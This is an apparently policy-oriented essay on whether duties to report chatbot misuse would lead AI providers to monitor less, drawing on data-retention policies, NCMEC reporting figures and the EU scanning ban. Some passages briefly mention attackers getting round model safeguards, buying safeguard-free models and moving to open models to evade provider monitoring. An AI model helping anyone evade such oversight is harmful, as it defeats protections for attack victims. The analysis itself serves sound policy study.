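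OpenAI can end a customer's zero retention on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. But it promises written notice in advance, which would alert a dishonest customer. Under another option, OpenAI stores the content encrypted and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". A duty to review would therefore override this exclusion, and customers might leave as a result.

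None of this is available to people with ordinary consumer accounts. OpenAI's zero retention doesn't cover its Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, and Anthropic stores consumers' conversations too. In case D, the planned shooting, the provider of a consumer chatbot would normally have the messages on its servers, so it could avoid knowing about them only by not flagging or reading them.

#### Competition over privacy

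Anthropic chose to look more closely for misuse before any law required it to. In a risk report in August, it wrote that requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Axios reported. OpenAI instead promised the same month to keep offering zero retention on frontier models, and Anthropic soon relaxed its own rule for eligible businesses.

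Safety concerns can evidently outweigh commercial ones for a while. But the customers who object to monitoring are large and well organised, and a duty triggered by knowledge of misuse would give providers another reason to monitor less. If every provider had to retain data, none would fear losing those customers to a competitor that didn't. But hospitals and law firms, which have good reasons to want their data not to be retained, would lose that option.

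### What online platforms did under a similar rule

US platforms have faced this incentive for years, because federal law requires them to report child sexual exploitation they know about but not to search for it. Some still search on a very large scale. Eight companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Discord, made 81 per cent of the reports that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received in 2025, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but just over 300 filed a report in 2025, and 78 used its list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images.

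In 2023 Facebook filed about 17.8 million reports and Apple filed 267. Apple had dropped a plan to scan customers' cloud photos, and it encrypts its messaging service. But Facebook is also a social network where strangers share pictures, so it would probably have more to report even if both companies searched equally hard. Apple defended its choice by citing privacy and security, and we can't tell from these figures whether the reporting duty influenced it.

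Encryption further complicates the comparison. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* links that year's fall in reports to Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading messages in transit, and to "bundling", which combines related incidents into one report. Bundling reduces the count without hiding any abuse. WhatsApp, which had encrypted its messages for years, was still among the three platforms that reported most. A platform can act on users' complaints and profile pictures even when it can't read messages.

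NCMEC's *Data Insights* cautions that its figures measure only the level of reporting, not how common the crimes are. A company that files few reports may have few offenders among its users, or it may not be looking for them.

The European Union provides a better test because the same companies had to change how they searched. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began prohibiting platforms from voluntarily scanning messages for abuse material. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 per cent before the EU passed a temporary exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption lapsed in April 2026. In July the EU announced that it would reinstate it until April 2028, this time excluding certain end-to-end encrypted communications.

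The fall is strong evidence that reports drop when companies stop searching. It is little evidence of whether a reporting duty makes companies stop, since these companies stopped because the law required them to. The closest test of that is the REPORT Act of 2024, which widened the duty and raised the fines. Reports of enticement and trafficking, the newly covered crimes, then rose steeply. They should have stagnated if companies had mainly been influenced by fear of learning about crimes they would have to report. Some of the rise may have come from cases that platforms already knew about and had not bothered to report, so it doesn't prove that they searched harder, but it is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from searching.

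OpenAI's behaviour also counts against the strongest version of the argument. The duty to report gave it a legal reason not to look, but it made an exception to its privacy promise to keep checking uploads for child abuse images. These images are an unusually easy case, though, because hardly any customers object to the scan and matching uploads against fingerprints of known images makes mistakes rare. A provider that searched for violent intentions would have neither advantage.

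### Whether the law can stop providers from looking away

Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as a defence, given the evidence that chatbots can contribute to serious harm. This is more plausible in a negligence case, where a court can ask what a careful company would have noticed, than under a statute that requires actual knowledge. The US Supreme Court described wilful blindness narrowly in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

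A provider that switched off review for one account just after a classifier flagged it might meet that test. A provider that had offered zero retention to every approved customer for years probably wouldn't, because it had a respectable reason for the policy and no belief about any particular user.

Providers also have their own reasons to look for misuse. Thieves use computing capacity that nobody pays for, attackers try to get round the models' safeguards, and a scandal can drive customers away. These interests give providers a strong reason to look in case B and a fairly strong one in case A, the request for malware. They are weakest in case C, where an employee pastes customer records into a prompt, because the provider loses nothing if the employer never finds out. In case D the provider mainly has to worry about its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit, and either concern could lead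 it to review more carefully or to avoid having anything to review.

Requiring monitoring is the surest way to keep providers looking for misuse, but how much it affects privacy depends on what they must monitor. A law could make providers check each API key for sudden changes in the number and origin of requests, which they can do without reading prompts. Requiring them to search conversations for violent plans would expose everyone's private writing to inspection, and in the United States a company's search could then count as a government search.

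A milder law could prohibit a provider from reducing its monitoring of an account it has flagged, or require it to keep classifier results for a fixed period, as Anthropic already does for customers with zero retention. It could also transfer the duty to warn an attacked organisation to the deployer where the deployer holds the logs and receives the alerts. That would close an obvious gap in theory, but a small deployer may have nobody to read the alerts, and a dishonest one would ignore them.

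Regulators could also make companies explain how they look for misuse. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), publishes accounts of individual companies' efforts against child sexual exploitation. Its entry on Apple has separate sections on detecting grooming and sexual extortion and on blocking links to known abuse material. Similar accounts from AI providers would show whether they stored or reviewed less after a new duty took effect, which outsiders can't easily establish now.

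### Misuse that moves out of sight

Even a provider that keeps looking for misuse can see only what happens on its own service. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. Attackers were running software designed to test defences, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

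Anybody can download an open model and run it. When attackers do this on their own computers, no provider sees the prompts, so a duty to notify would apply to nobody. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models, and that underground markets sell versions without safeguards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so Anthropic's figures probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

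Resold access is different, because the requests may still reach a provider that can examine them. If the reseller is using stolen keys, quickly notifying the keys' owners would cut off its access. The law could also cover companies that host open models for paying customers, since they too process the prompts.

The NCSC's account doesn't show that a duty would drive attackers away. The rise happened without one, and attackers already had reasons to leave, including low prices and the risk of a ban. A duty to call the police would give them a stronger reason, because they can't escape arrest by opening another account, as they can a ban. A duty to notify the deployer would add less, although an end user in case A might well download a model instead if they knew the bank would hear about a request for malware.

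Some of the attacks that move to open models are still visible. The NCSC found the current tools noisy and easy to detect, so an organisation that monitors its own network may notice an intruder without help from an AI company.

Displacement matters less in the other cases. The thief in case B wants free access to a hosted model, and if notices persuade thieves to use open models instead, the owner of the key is better off. The employee in case C isn't trying to hide from anyone. Someone in case D who confides in a familiar chatbot may never think of installing another, but a person who has planned carefully enough to worry about a report to the police could install one in an afternoon.
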